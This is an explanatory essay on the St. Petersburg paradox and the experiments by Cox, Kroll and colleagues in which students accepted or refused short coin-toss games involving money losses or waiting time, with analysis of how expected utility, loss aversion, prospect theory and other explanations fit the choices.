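# The Cox, Kroll, Lichters, Sadiraj and Vogt experiments on the St. Petersburg paradox

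## The St. Petersburg game and its finite versions

The St. Petersburg paradox is a three-hundred-year-old puzzle about a coin-tossing game whose average payoff is infinite, yet which hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play. *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, by Cox, Kroll and colleagues (*Business Research*, 2019, volume 12, pages 27–44; online from October 2018), reports experiments that replaced the prizes with losses. Students accepted or refused nine short versions of the game, in which they could lose their own money in one experiment and time spent waiting in the other. The longer the game, the more students refused it, as other students had done in an earlier experiment with winnings. This happened even though most members of a separate group took the riskier option when the stakes were minutes of waiting.

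In the original game someone tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player receives 2^n euros: 2 for a head straight away, 4 for one tail and then a head, 8 for two tails and then a head, with no upper limit. The oldest rule for pricing such a gamble uses its expected value, the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so the payoff doubles from one toss to the next while the probability halves, and the two cancel:

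(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible toss adds 1 euro to the expected value, and there is no last toss, so the expected value is infinite. The prize itself is always finite and usually small. Half of all games pay 2 euros, and three quarters pay 4 or less. Someone who paid 100 euros for a ticket would lose money 63 times out of 64. Yet a person who goes by expected value should be willing to pay 100 euros, or even a million, to play.

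This is an apparent counterexample to the rule rather than strictly a contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out. People do not pay such prices, and it is hard to believe that they ought to. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, in a letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, using a die instead of a coin. Gabriel Cramer simplified it to coin tosses in 1728 and remarked that no reasonable man would give 20 ducats for the chance.

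### Bernoulli's answer and Menger's reply

In 1738, Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published the answer that made the game famous. It appeared in the journal of the Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, which gave the game its name. The English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), still values a gamble by an average, but it averages the usefulness, or utility, of the money instead of the amount, because a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. Bernoulli hypothesized that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Adding up such gains makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth, so going from 100 ducats to 200 is as good as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

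People whose utility curve flattens in this way are cautious about risk. Bernoulli gives the example of a player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 of them on an even chance, and so ends with either 50 or 150. The average is still 100, but with logarithmic utility the prospect is worth only the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87 ducats. Accepting this fair bet therefore leaves the player worse off by the equivalent of more than 13 ducats.

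Economists now call such a person risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. In expected utility theory, which grew out of Bernoulli's paper, these attitudes come entirely from utility curvature, which is how the value of each additional unit changes as the amount grows. A person is risk-averse if each additional unit is worth less to them than the last, and risk-seeking if it is worth more. If every unit is worth the same, utility is a straight line and the person values a gamble at its expected value.

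With logarithmic utility, the St. Petersburg game has a finite expected utility, because each further toss doubles the prize but adds only a fixed amount of utility, while the probability halves. Bernoulli's prizes start at 1 ducat and are half of those above, so each toss adds 1/2 to the expected value, which is still infinite. He found the game worth exactly 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, and about 3, 4 and 6 ducats to people with 10, 100 and 1,000. Cramer had reached similar figures ten years earlier. He got 2.9 ducats by setting utility equal to the square root of the prize, and 13 by assuming that any sum above 2^24 ducats (about 17 million) would please him no more than 2^24 ducats.

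These numbers are sensible, but they depend on how fast the prizes grow. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger brought the paradox back by making the prizes grow faster, as Neugebauer (2010) recounts in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. If the prize for a first head on toss n is e^(2^n) instead of 2^n, its logarithm is 2^n. Its probability is still 1/2^n, so every toss adds 1 to the expected utility, as it did to the expected payoff in the original game. The prizes grow very quickly, from about 7 euros for the first toss to 55 for the second, 2,981 for the third, nearly 9 million for the fourth and about 79 trillion for the fifth.

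For any unbounded utility function, there is a version of the game with infinite expected utility. If the first head comes on toss n, the game pays a sum whose utility is 2^n, which always exists because the function has no ceiling. Only bounded utility rules out such a game, and many economists have accepted the bound for that reason. Cox and colleagues object that this replaces one paradox with another, because people with bounded utility show implausible caution about large stakes. Under Cramer's ceiling on utility, for example, a man who already owned 2^24 ducats would refuse to risk one of them on a 99 per cent chance of doubling his fortune.

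In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) rejects Menger's argument as a mathematical mistake. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a ticket price that could leave the player with nothing brings an infinite loss of utility, which Menger never weighed against the infinite gain. Peters is right on the narrow point that even Menger's game stops being attractive to someone with logarithmic utility at some price, so the textbook statement that such a player would pay any finite amount is too strong.

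But the expected utility remains infinite at every price that doesn't risk ruin, so the theory still recommends paying a price that would leave the player with one cent if the first toss is a head, which happens half the time. Peters concedes that real people would be ill-advised to follow this. Some unbounded utility functions also lack the penalty for ruin. Cramer's square root is zero at zero wealth, and a player with that utility would stake an entire fortune on a game with prizes of 4^n. Menger's reply therefore holds in the form that matters here, which is that a flattening utility curve does not by itself keep people from paying outrageous prices for some game of this type.

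### The bank that cannot pay

Another objection, which does not involve utility, is that nobody offering the game could pay every prize it promises. Neugebauer finds this point in Buffon and Poisson. Shapley (1972) argues in *The Petersburg Paradox* that no rational person would expect to receive the promised payoff, so even someone who values money in proportion to its amount could rationally bid low.

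If the bank can pay at most 2^m euros, and pays that sum for every longer run of tails, the game's expected value is m + 1 euros. Tosses 1 to m − 1 add 1 euro each, as before. The game reaches toss m with probability 1/2^(m−1), and the prize from there on is always 2^m euros, so toss m and all later tosses together add 2 euros. *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) gives the example of a bank with 2^25 dollars, about 33.6 million, where the expected value is 26 dollars.

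With a cap of 35 billion euros, the game is worth about 35 euros. The formula gives 36 euros for a cap of 2^35, or 34.4 billion, and the value is exactly 35 if the game simply stops after 35 tosses and pays nothing. Doubling the bank's wealth adds one euro. Almost all of the infinite expected value therefore comes from prizes that nobody could pay, and a person who declines to pay 50 euros to play against a billionaire is acting consistently with expected value theory.

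Philosophers have replied to the objection that no bank could cover every possible prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a central bank that writes the cheque after the coin has landed, when the sum is known and finite, and prizes other than money, such as days in heaven. It also reports Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's argument that doubting the bank does not make the game's expected value finite. If the player gives the promise any chance above zero of being good, that chance multiplied by infinity is still infinity. These replies are relevant to how an ideally rational agent should value an idealised game, but they don't help an experimenter who wants to observe people choosing with real money. Subjects who bid low for the infinite game may be cautious or may not believe the offer, and the experimenter cannot tell which from their bids.

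So experimenters limit the number of tosses. With at most nine tosses, the largest prize is 512 euros, which a laboratory can pay. The short games are still relevant to the full game, because one can treat the St. Petersburg game as the limit of a series of games that stop after ten tosses, eleven, twelve and so on. An experiment can test whether people choose according to expected value as the series lengthens.

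### The positive and the negative game

The earlier experiment, which Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt ran in Magdeburg in 2007 and published in 2009, used what may be called the positive game. The coin is tossed at most n times. If the first head comes on toss i, the player receives 2^i euros, and if no head comes, the player receives nothing. The expected prize is n euros, since each of the n possible tosses adds 1 euro. The entry fee was 25 cents less than that, so 2.75 euros for n = 3 and 8.75 euros for n = 9. Anyone who goes by expected value should accept all nine games, since each yields an average gain of 25 cents.

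The 2019 paper reversed the signs. In the negative game, the player first receives n euros, then pays back 2^i euros if the first head comes on toss i, or nothing if no head comes. The expected repayment is n by the same sum, so playing and refusing both have an expected value of zero. The version with waiting time works the same way. The player's fixed wait is cut by n minutes, and the coin then adds 2^i minutes, or none if no head comes. With a fixed wait of 10 minutes and n = 3, the player waits 9, 11, 15 or 7 minutes, and the average weighted by probability is 10.

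Reversing the signs distinguishes between explanations that the positive game cannot separate. For example, someone who ignores tiny probabilities should find a long positive game overpriced and a long negative game a bargain. In the negative game for money, every prize is a loss or nothing, but the player is paid at the start and so often comes out ahead.

Here are the net results of two neighbouring negative games, in euros:

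| First head on toss | n = 3: result | n = 3: probability | n = 4: result | n = 4: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1/2 | +2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | −5 | 1/8 | −4 | 1/8 |
| 4 | – | – | −12 | 1/16 |
| No head | +3 | 1/8 | +4 | 1/16 |

For n = 3 the average is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.625 + 0.375 = 0, and for n = 4 it is 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 0. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, rises from 5 for n = 3 to 14 for n = 4 and 941 for n = 9. With nine tosses, the player gains money almost 88 per cent of the time, but never more than 9 euros, and loses 503 euros in one game out of 512 on average.

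A larger variance alone would not settle how a cautious person ranks the two games, because utility can depend on more than the variance. The relation between them is in fact stronger. Cox and colleagues state that each longer game is a mean-preserving spread of the one before, which means that it is the shorter game with extra fair gambles attached to its results. They call the proof tedious, but there is a short one. Take the game with n = 3 and replace each result by an even chance of two others:

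- +3 becomes +4 or +2
- +1 becomes 0 or +2
- −1 becomes −4 or +2
- −5 becomes −12 or +2

The average of each pair equals the number it replaces, and the result is exactly the game with n = 4. The same step works for a game of any length and adds one toss before the shorter game. If that toss is heads, the game ends at once, and if it is tails, whatever the player would have had to pay back in the shorter game doubles. In either case, the player receives one more euro at the start.

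Expected utility theory makes firm predictions about the negative games if a person's utility curves the same way over the whole range of results. A risk-averse person refuses every negative game, because refusing gives a sure zero and playing gives a gamble that averages zero. A risk-seeking person prefers the gamble and accepts every game. A risk-neutral person is indifferent, so refusing a negative game is not evidence against expected value, unlike refusing a positive game, which has an expected profit of 25 cents. A refusal of a negative game is informative only alongside an independent measure of risk attitudes among the same kind of people.

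Because of the extra spread, the length of the game also matters. Risk-averse people find each longer game worse than the last, while risk-seeking people find it better. A perfectly consistent risk-averse person would still refuse all nine games, so predicting that the share of refusals rises with n requires another assumption, that people waver or make mistakes more often when little is at stake. A risk-averse group should then refuse more often as the games get longer, and the few refusals in a risk-seeking group should become rarer.

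## What the experiments did and found

### Paying for a chance to win

The later experiments used the same nine games as the one that Cox and colleagues ran in Magdeburg in 2007. In that experiment, thirty subjects each received a sheet that listed the positive games in order of length, with the entry fee beside each, and wrote yes or no next to every game. The experimenter then drew a numbered ball from a bingo cage to select the one game whose answer would count. Anyone who had written yes to that game paid the fee with their own money and played. Because any of the nine answers could count, subjects had a reason to treat each one as real.

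| Maximum number of tosses | Fee (euros) | Accepted (of 30) | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 26 | 87% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 26 | 87% |
| 3 | 2.75 | 24 | 80% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 19 | 63% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 16 | 53% |
| 6 | 5.75 | 13 | 43% |
| 7 | 6.75 | 8 | 27% |
| 8 | 7.75 | 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 8.75 | 5 | 17% |

The subjects refused 127 of the 270 offers. Only four accepted all nine games, as someone who decides by expected value would have done.

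As these games get longer, the results spread more widely, and the average profit of 25 cents falls from a third of the fee for one toss to less than 3 per cent of the fee for nine. A person who judges a game by its return on the stake would therefore also lose interest as the games get longer. The negative games don't have this complication, because their average profit is zero at every length.

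To estimate how many subjects were not risk-neutral, Cox and colleagues fitted a model with two types of person. One type intends to accept every game and the other intends to refuse every game, but both sometimes answer by mistake. With one error rate for all nine games, the estimated share of the refusing type is 48 per cent (90 per cent confidence interval 30 to 67). With separate error rates for games 1 to 4 and games 5 to 9, the share rises to 77 per cent, but the error rate for the first four games is 50 per cent. This treats the answers to those games as random, although subjects accepted 79 per cent of them. The model has no type for people who intend to accept the short games and refuse the long ones, as most subjects apparently did, so the acceptance figures in the table are more informative than either estimate.

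### Losing money

For Experiment 1, the negative games with money, Cox and colleagues recruited 15 students by email. The invitation warned them that they could lose real money and would have to pay it themselves, though they could choose to avoid any loss. At a first meeting, the students received 10 euros for taking part, heard the warning again and signed a form agreeing to pay any losses. They made their choices two weeks later. People tend to gamble more freely with money they have just been given, which economists call the house-money effect, and the delay gave the students time to start thinking of the 10 euros as their own.

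*Das Nutzenkonzept und Probleme bei der Erklärung individueller Entscheidungen* (2010) reports that all 15 came back. This doctoral dissertation by Eike Kroll, one of the 2019 paper's five authors, describes the experiments in more detail. The sheet had the same layout as in 2007, except that it now listed what the student would receive for playing.

The shortest negative game was an even chance of winning or losing one euro, and six of the 15 students (40 per cent) refused it. Seven (47 per cent) refused the game with two tosses, and ten (67 per cent) refused the game with three. Refusal rates in the positive games of the same lengths were 13, 13 and 20 per cent, but the levels are not comparable because only the positive games offered a profit on average.

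As the games got longer, refusals kept rising and no student became more willing to play. The rank correlation between the number of tosses and the number of refusals was 0.983, where 1 would mean that every longer game had more refusals than the one before. The refusal rates also correlated with those from the positive games, at 0.941.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on nine totals from the same few people, and any two series that both rise fairly steadily will correlate strongly, whatever the cause. They do establish the direction, but the refusal rates themselves are very uncertain. With 15 students, an observed rate of 40 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16 and 68 per cent.

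Cox and colleagues did not measure these students' attitudes to risk. They acknowledged that the evidence is mixed, but assumed the students were risk-seeking because earlier research found that people often gamble to avoid a financial loss. That assumption looks doubtful for these games. Students who refused to play lost nothing, so they had no sure loss to avoid, and those who played could come out ahead. If the 15 were risk-averse, their refusals would not be surprising.

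Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for an experiment with real losses may be unusual, and that some may not believe they will have to pay. They designed Experiment 2 to deal with these problems.

### The list of choices about waiting

In Experiment 2, the stakes were minutes of waiting in a laboratory cabin instead of euros, without books, phones or other entertainment. Kroll reasoned that people experience all waiting as a loss, so a game that only lengthens or shortens a wait does not mix gains with losses as the money games do. Participants met only once this time, because people are unlikely to offset minutes of waiting against a cash fee.

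According to the 2019 paper, 86 students took part, each for a fee of 8 euros. Thirty-six of them filled in a Holt–Laury list, a standard measure of attitudes to risk made up of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Here the safer lottery meant a wait of 30 or 40 minutes and the riskier one a wait of 5 or 60 minutes. In each row, the chance of the shorter wait was the same for both lotteries, rising from 10 per cent in row 1 to 100 per cent in row 10. One row, drawn at random, determined how long the student really waited.

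In the first rows the riskier lottery is the worse choice, since it almost certainly gives a full hour. In the last row it gives 5 minutes for sure, while the other lottery gives 30. Everyone should therefore switch to the riskier lottery at some point, and the row where a person switches indicates their attitude to risk.

| Row | Chance of the shorter wait | Average wait, safer lottery | Average wait, riskier lottery | Students who switched here |
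|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39 min | 54.5 min | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 38 min | 49 min | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 37 min | 43.5 min | 6 |
| 4 | 40% | 36 min | 38 min | 19 |
| 5 | 50% | 35 min | 32.5 min | 4 |
| 6 | 60% | 34 min | 27 min | 2 |
| 7 | 70% | 33 min | 21.5 min | 2 |
| 8–10 | 80–100% | 32–30 min | 16–5 min | 1 |

A person who cares only about the average wait switches in row 5, where the riskier lottery first has the shorter average wait. Anyone who switches earlier is accepting a longer average wait for a chance of a 5-minute one, which counts as risk-seeking. Of the 36 students, 27 switched earlier, or 75 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 58 to 88). Cox and colleagues class the other nine as risk-averse. Kroll more accurately leaves the four who switched in row 5 unclassified, since they could be risk-neutral or lean slightly either way.

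### The waiting games

The other 50 students decided whether to play the nine negative games with waiting time. Anyone who refused a game had a fixed base wait. This was 10 minutes for half the students and 45 minutes for the other half, so the researchers could see whether the starting point mattered. Again, only the answer for one randomly drawn game counted.

The game with nine tosses looks like this:

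| First head on toss | Probability | Wait from a 10-minute base | Wait from a 45-minute base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 min | 38 min |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 min | 40 min |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9 min | 44 min |
| 4 | 1/16 | 17 min | 52 min |
| 5 | 1/32 | 33 min | 68 min |
| 6 | 1/64 | 65 min | 100 min |
| 7 | 1/128 | 129 min | 164 min |
| 8 | 1/256 | 257 min | 292 min |
| 9 | 1/512 | 513 min | 548 min |
| No head | 1/512 | 1 min | 36 min |

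From either base, the player has about an 88 per cent chance of a shorter wait. From the 10-minute base, there is also a 1 in 512 chance of sitting in the cabin for 513 minutes, more than eight and a half hours. The average wait equals the base wait, so a risk-seeking student should accept the gamble.

In the 10-minute group, two of the 25 students refused every game, and most of the others accepted the first game but switched to refusing once the games reached some length. Nobody accepted all nine games. The rank correlation between the number of tosses and the number of refusals was 0.880 in the 10-minute group and 0.953 in the 45-minute group. Refusal rates in the two groups correlated at 0.922 and 0.937 with those from the positive games for money.

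The 2019 paper and the dissertation show the refusal rates for the waiting games only as bar charts, but some of the numbers can be worked out from the reported p-values. Fewer students accepted the long games in the 45-minute group than in the 10-minute group. Cox and colleagues tested whether this difference could be due to chance, and report a p-value of 0.609 for both seven and eight tosses. With 25 students in each group, three acceptances against one gives that p-value, so 22 students refused these games in the 10-minute group and 24 in the 45-minute group. If three quarters of the students had been risk-seeking about these games too, about 19 in each group should have accepted.

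Cox and colleagues also looked for participants who became more willing to play as the games got longer. They found three in the 10-minute group and one in the 45-minute group. The counts match the numbers who accepted seven and eight tosses, so these may well be the same four people.

### How far the list applies to the games

The main result of the 2019 paper is the conflict between choices on the list and choices in the games. No student did both tasks, so the data can't show whether someone who gambled on the list would have refused the long games.

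This weakness is modest if the researchers assigned students to the groups at random. Nine of the 36 list-takers were not classed as risk-seeking, while 46 of the 50 players refused the game with seven tosses, and chance alone would hardly ever produce such a gap between similar groups. Cox and colleagues state that they divided the 86 students at random, but Kroll describes the list as a separate experiment with 37 students, one of whom he excluded for switching back and forth. He gives their fee as 6 euros instead of 8, and the instructions in his appendix also show 6 euros for the list and 8 for the games.

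The two accounts give the same number of students switching in each row, so they almost certainly describe the same data. This makes it doubtful that the students were randomly assigned. Both sets of students came from the same university and were recruited through the same software, so a large difference in their attitudes is unlikely, but random assignment would have guarded against one better.

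The data are also older than the article's 2019 date suggests. Kroll's dissertation, submitted in February 2010, already included the data from the 15 students with money losses and the 50 with waiting times. A January 2009 working paper by Kroll and Vogt had the same title and main finding as the 2019 article. The waiting-time data probably go back to that paper, though its abstract gives no sample sizes to confirm this. The three publications should therefore not count as independent confirmations of one another. The conclusion became more cautious over the years. In 2009, Kroll and Vogt placed the paradox at the very core of human decision-making, whereas the 2019 article concludes only that the arguments made so far cannot resolve it.

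A more serious limitation is that the list has little in common with the long games. Of the 27 risk-seeking students, 19 switched to the riskier lottery in row 4, where it was only 2 minutes longer on average. They had still chosen the safer one in row 3, where the difference was 6.5 minutes. Switching in row 4 is the mildest risk-seeking the list can detect, and only eight students showed more.

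The longest wait on the list was 60 minutes, and every uncertain outcome had a probability of at least 10 per cent. In the nine-toss game from a 10-minute base, every result that lengthens the wait has a probability of 1/16 or less. Waits of more than an hour occur in fewer than 3 per cent of games, yet they account for about 4 minutes of the 10-minute average. Responses to the list show that many students would gamble on waits of up to an hour at substantial odds, but not how they felt about a small chance of losing a whole working day, which might mean missing an exam or the last train home.

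However, the hour-long limit cannot account for all the refusals. Kroll notes that most players already refused the five-toss game, in which 32 extra minutes were possible. From a 10-minute base, the longest possible wait in that game is 37 minutes. The list covered waits of that length, but not at a probability of 1 in 32.

The layout of the answer sheet may also have affected the answers. In all three experiments, the games appeared on a single page in order of length, below a table that ran up to 512 euros or minutes. People who see nine similar questions in ascending order may feel that their answer ought to change at some point. This would make the three experiments' results more alike than they otherwise would be. The layout doesn't explain why people changed from yes to no and hardly ever from no to yes, but a random order would have removed the doubt about its effect.

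### Whether the students believed the offer

A student might reasonably have doubted that the university would keep anyone in a cabin until late in the evening. According to Kroll, the session length given in the recruitment notice was longer than anyone actually waited, but that doesn't show that it allowed for a wait of 513 minutes.

Cox and colleagues reply that such doubts should have made the long games more popular. Each additional toss is certain to shorten the wait by another minute, in exchange for the risk of a very long wait that the student doesn't expect anyone to enforce. For example, if students in the 10-minute group believed they could leave after two hours whatever the coin did, their average wait would be 9.9 minutes with seven tosses, 9.4 with eight and 8.6 with nine, compared with 10 minutes for refusing. The same reasoning applies to a student who did not believe that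 anyone would collect 503 euros.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that the penalties were not real, because that suspicion would have led to fewer refusals. It does not address a more general distrust, since a student who suspected a trick behind an offer with such large numbers might have refused as a precaution, and more readily as the numbers grew. The two experiments do not distinguish this caution from a dislike of the gamble itself.

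## Which explanations fit choices about both gains and losses

In the positive game with nine tosses, 25 of 30 subjects refused to pay 8.75 euros for the prize determined by the coin. In the negative game for money, at least ten of 15 refused to take 9 euros and owe that same prize. If a person puts the same price on the prize whether they receive it or pay it, refusing the positive game implies a price of at most 8.75 euros and refusing the negative game implies a price of at least 9, so no single price can explain both refusals.

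Different people faced the two games, so no individual made contradictory choices. But most people in each group refused, so an explanation of typical behaviour has to account for both refusals. Cox and colleagues' case against several standard explanations relies on this point, though they do not put it this way.

### Rules that shrink the prize

Many proposed solutions to the paradox use some rule to lower the value of the prize. Such a rule explains why people refuse long positive games, but it also implies that they would find long negative games attractive.

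| Rule | Value of the nine-toss prize | Positive game (pay 8.75 euros) | Negative game (receive 9 euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 9 euros | Accept | Indifferent |
| Tail neglect, from 1/64 down | 5 euros | Refuse | Accept |
| Expectancy heuristic | 4 euros | Refuse | Accept |
| Median heuristic | 2 euros | Refuse | Accept |

Tail neglect means treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. If the cut-off is 1/64, only the first five tosses count, and each adds 1 euro. The nine-toss negative game then brings 9 euros and seems to cost 5. Each toss after the fifth brings another euro at no apparent cost, so refusals should fall as the games get longer, but they rose for both money and waiting time. Buffon's much lower cut-off of 1/10,000 doesn't help either, because no outcome in these games is rarer than 1/512, so all nine games would keep their expected value.

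The evidence for tail neglect comes from studies of gains. Neugebauer auctioned single games to students in Hannover and Granada. The highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding below their true value. Each student in Granada saw only one version. The median bid was 1.10 euros when the top prize was 16 euros, 1.58 when it was 32, 1.50 when it was 64, 1.94 when it was 128 and 2.00 when it was 1,024. The differences among the four games with top prizes of 32 euros or more were not statistically significant. In a survey of 361 people in Hannover, the median offer was 3 euros for every top prize from 32 to 1,000 euros. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore probabilities below 1/32.

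The failure to find a difference is not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. The Granada medians do drift upwards, and the groups had only 28 to 62 members. Stated offers were also unreliable. Of the 99 people in the survey who offered 5 euros or more, only 19 bought the game when they could get it for 5.

Neugebauer limits the claim to buyers. He suspects that a seller of the game has a different cut-off, since a sensible person may ignore a small chance of finding money but not a small chance of disaster, and he leaves the seller's cut-off to later work. The player of a negative game is in the seller's position, taking a fixed sum and owing the prize. Cox and colleagues do not make this connection, but their results support his suspicion. One could restrict tail neglect to gains, but it would then not explain why people refuse the negative games.

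Under the median heuristic, people value a gamble at its middle outcome instead of its average. In a 2009 experiment by two biologists, 20 people bidding with real money offered a median of $1.75 for the original game, where the smallest prize was $1. Hypothetical bids hardly changed when the experimenters cut the game short, as the heuristic predicts, because the middle outcome stays the same.

The heuristic fits the 2007 choices less well. With three tosses, the middle prize is 2 euros and the fee was 2.75 euros, yet most subjects paid the fee. In the negative game with nine tosses, the middle result is a profit of 7 euros, so anyone who followed the heuristic would have played.

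Newer data have the same gap. Mattalia (2025), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, asked almost 1,500 students in Turin what they would pay for a seven-toss game with an expected value of 3.50 euros. The group averages were between 1.54 and 3.38 euros. The averages for the unlimited game were higher, but below 8 euros. Mattalia takes these results as support for tail neglect and for the expectancy heuristic, in which people value the game at the prize for its expected length of two tosses.

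Neither rule easily explains why the average answer rose from the limited game to the unlimited one, which adds only prizes that don't count under either rule. A few very high answers could have pulled the averages up. The questions were also hypothetical and concerned only gains, so the answers can't separate these rules from the explanations that follow.

Language models respond differently to a shortened game. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the original game to 28 models, and 26 made finite bids, with a median of 10 dollars. When the game stopped after 20 tosses, 26 models bid exactly its expected value of 21 dollars. A low bid for the original game is therefore poor evidence that a model weighs risk as people do, although the study had no human answers to the same prompts.

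### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Cox and colleagues combine it with an S-shaped utility curve, on which each additional euro gained or lost matters less than the one before.

They prove that such a person never accepts both a game and its mirror image. Let G be the sum of the utilities of a game's gains, each multiplied by its probability, and let L be the same sum for its losses, counted as a positive number. Losses weigh λ times as much as gains, with λ at least 1, so the game is worth G − λL and its mirror image is worth L − λG. Accepting the game requires G to be greater than λL, and therefore greater than L. Accepting the mirror image requires L to be greater than λG, and therefore greater than G, so the person cannot accept both.

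Cox and colleagues predict that, if people are loss averse, at least as many should refuse a short negative game as accept the positive game of the same length. In games of one to three tosses, at least 80 per cent accepted the positive games, but no more than 67 per cent refused the negative ones. They conclude that loss aversion does not fit these choices.

The test is looser than the proof, because the proof concerns one person and the rates come from two groups. The proof also assumes that people weight outcomes by their actual probabilities, which is a serious restriction. In addition, the 25-cent discount in the positive game means the two games are not exact mirror images. With one toss, the positive game offered a gain of 1.25 euros or a loss of 0.75, while the negative game offered a gain or loss of 1 euro. Someone with no loss aversion could accept the first and be indifferent to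 the second.

The one-toss negative game tests loss aversion more directly. It offers an even chance of winning or losing one euro, which a loss-averse person would refuse whatever the shape of the curve, but nine of the 15 students accepted. The students were volunteers and the stake was small, so the result is weak evidence of how loss-averse other people are.

The long games cause a different problem. Cox and colleagues work through an example in which utility follows the square root of the amount and losses count double. The value of the negative game is −1.00 for one toss, −0.69 for three, +0.03 for five and +1.54 for nine. Someone with these preferences would refuse the short negative games and accept the long ones, the reverse of what the students did. On the square-root curve, losing 503 euros is only about eight and a half times as bad as losing 7, so a huge but unlikely loss has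 little effect on the game's value. The positive games all have values below zero, including the short ones that most subjects accepted.

### Overweighting of small probabilities

The most serious objection to the paper's main conclusion is that people may give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Someone who does this could gamble on the waiting-time list and still refuse a long game. Cox and colleagues reject the idea that people treat small probabilities as zero, but they do not calculate what happens if people exaggerate them.

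Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory of 1992 allows the calculation. With their published parameters, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. A formula then converts each probability p into a weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The exponent c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The theory applies the formula to the chance of a result at least as extreme as a given outcome. The outcome's weight is this value minus the value for the next more extreme outcome. In the nine-toss negative game, the loss of 503 euros has a probability of 0.2 per cent and a weight of 1.3 per cent. The chance of losing at least 247 euros is 0.6 per cent, which the formula turns into 2.8 per cent. Subtracting 1.3 per cent leaves a weight of 1.5 per cent for the loss of 247 euros.

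Here are the resulting values for five of the nine lengths. A positive number means that the theory predicts acceptance.

| Tosses | Value of the positive game | Subjects who accepted it | Value of the negative game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 87% | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 80% | −1.4 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 53% | −4.1 |
| 6 | +0.1 | 43% | −6.2 |
| 9 | +4.2 | 17% | −16.2 |

The negative column fits the rise in refusals well. Playing the nine-toss game is as bad as losing about 9.40 euros for certain. Even without loss aversion, its value is −5.5, so the exaggerated probabilities alone make the game unattractive.

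The theory clearly fails in the positive column. It overweights the small chance of winning 512 euros, so it values the nine-toss game as much as a gift of about 5.10 euros. It predicts that people refuse the short games and accept the long ones, but they did the opposite. Changing the degree of loss aversion doesn't fix this because, with the other parameters unchanged, the theory predicts that a person accepts the one-toss game only if losses count less than about 1.45 times as much as gains, and refuses the nine-toss game only if they count more than about 3.55 times as much.

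The waiting-time results look very different under this theory. If every minute of waiting counts as a loss, as Kroll assumed, and the parameters for money also apply to minutes, a person with these parameters switches to the riskier lottery in row 3 of the Holt–Laury list, where the two lotteries are nearly equal in value. This switch is risk-seeking and comes one row before the most common choice. From a base of 10 minutes, the same person accepts the games with one, two and three tosses and refuses all longer ones. The nine-toss game is as bad as a certain wait of about 17.5 minutes. From a 45-minute base, it is as bad as a certain wait of 54 minutes.

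Cumulative prospect theory with its usual parameters therefore resolves the apparent conflict between the list and the games, which gives the 2019 paper its title. Those parameters come from choices about money, and slightly different ones would move the switching points. But the waiting data alone are little evidence that people's attitude to risk changed between the two tasks. The theory cannot, however, explain why people refused long positive games.

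### Misjudging the coin

One proposed repair to cumulative prospect theory allows for alternation bias, many people's tendency to expect heads and tails to alternate more than they do. After a tail, someone with this bias might put the chance of a head at 60 per cent, which makes long runs of tails seem rarer and gives the original game an expected value of only 7 euros. Kaivanto (2008), in *Alternation Bias and the Parameterization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, argues that the theory's usual parameters give the original game a finite value when this bias is included.

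Kaivanto and Kroll (2014), in *Alternation Bias and Reduction in St. Petersburg Gambles*, tested for this bias with real money. They offered subjects a choice between a series of coin tosses and a single draw from an urn with the same prizes and probabilities. Ninety per cent chose the urn, and 47.5 per cent still did so when it meant giving up a guaranteed one-euro bonus. In another experiment with smaller bonuses, everyone preferred the urn and 87.5 per cent gave up 20 cents for it. Subjects clearly did not treat the two gambles as equivalent.

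Alternation bias alone has the same problem as tail neglect. If a person believes that a head has a 60 per cent chance after each tail, the expected value of the nine-toss prize is about 6 euros, so they should refuse to pay 8.75 euros for it but accept 9 euros to take on the obligation to pay it. However, combining the bias with cumulative prospect theory gives a value of about −1 for the positive nine-toss game and −7 for the negative one, which predicts that people refuse both.

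The combination still doesn't fit the short positive games. The bias doesn't affect a single toss, so the one-toss game still has a value of −0.3, although most subjects accepted it. To fit the choices in the positive games, losses would have to count less than 1.45 times as much as gains for one toss, but more than about 1.95 times as much for nine. This gap is much smaller than before, and a stronger bias might close it.

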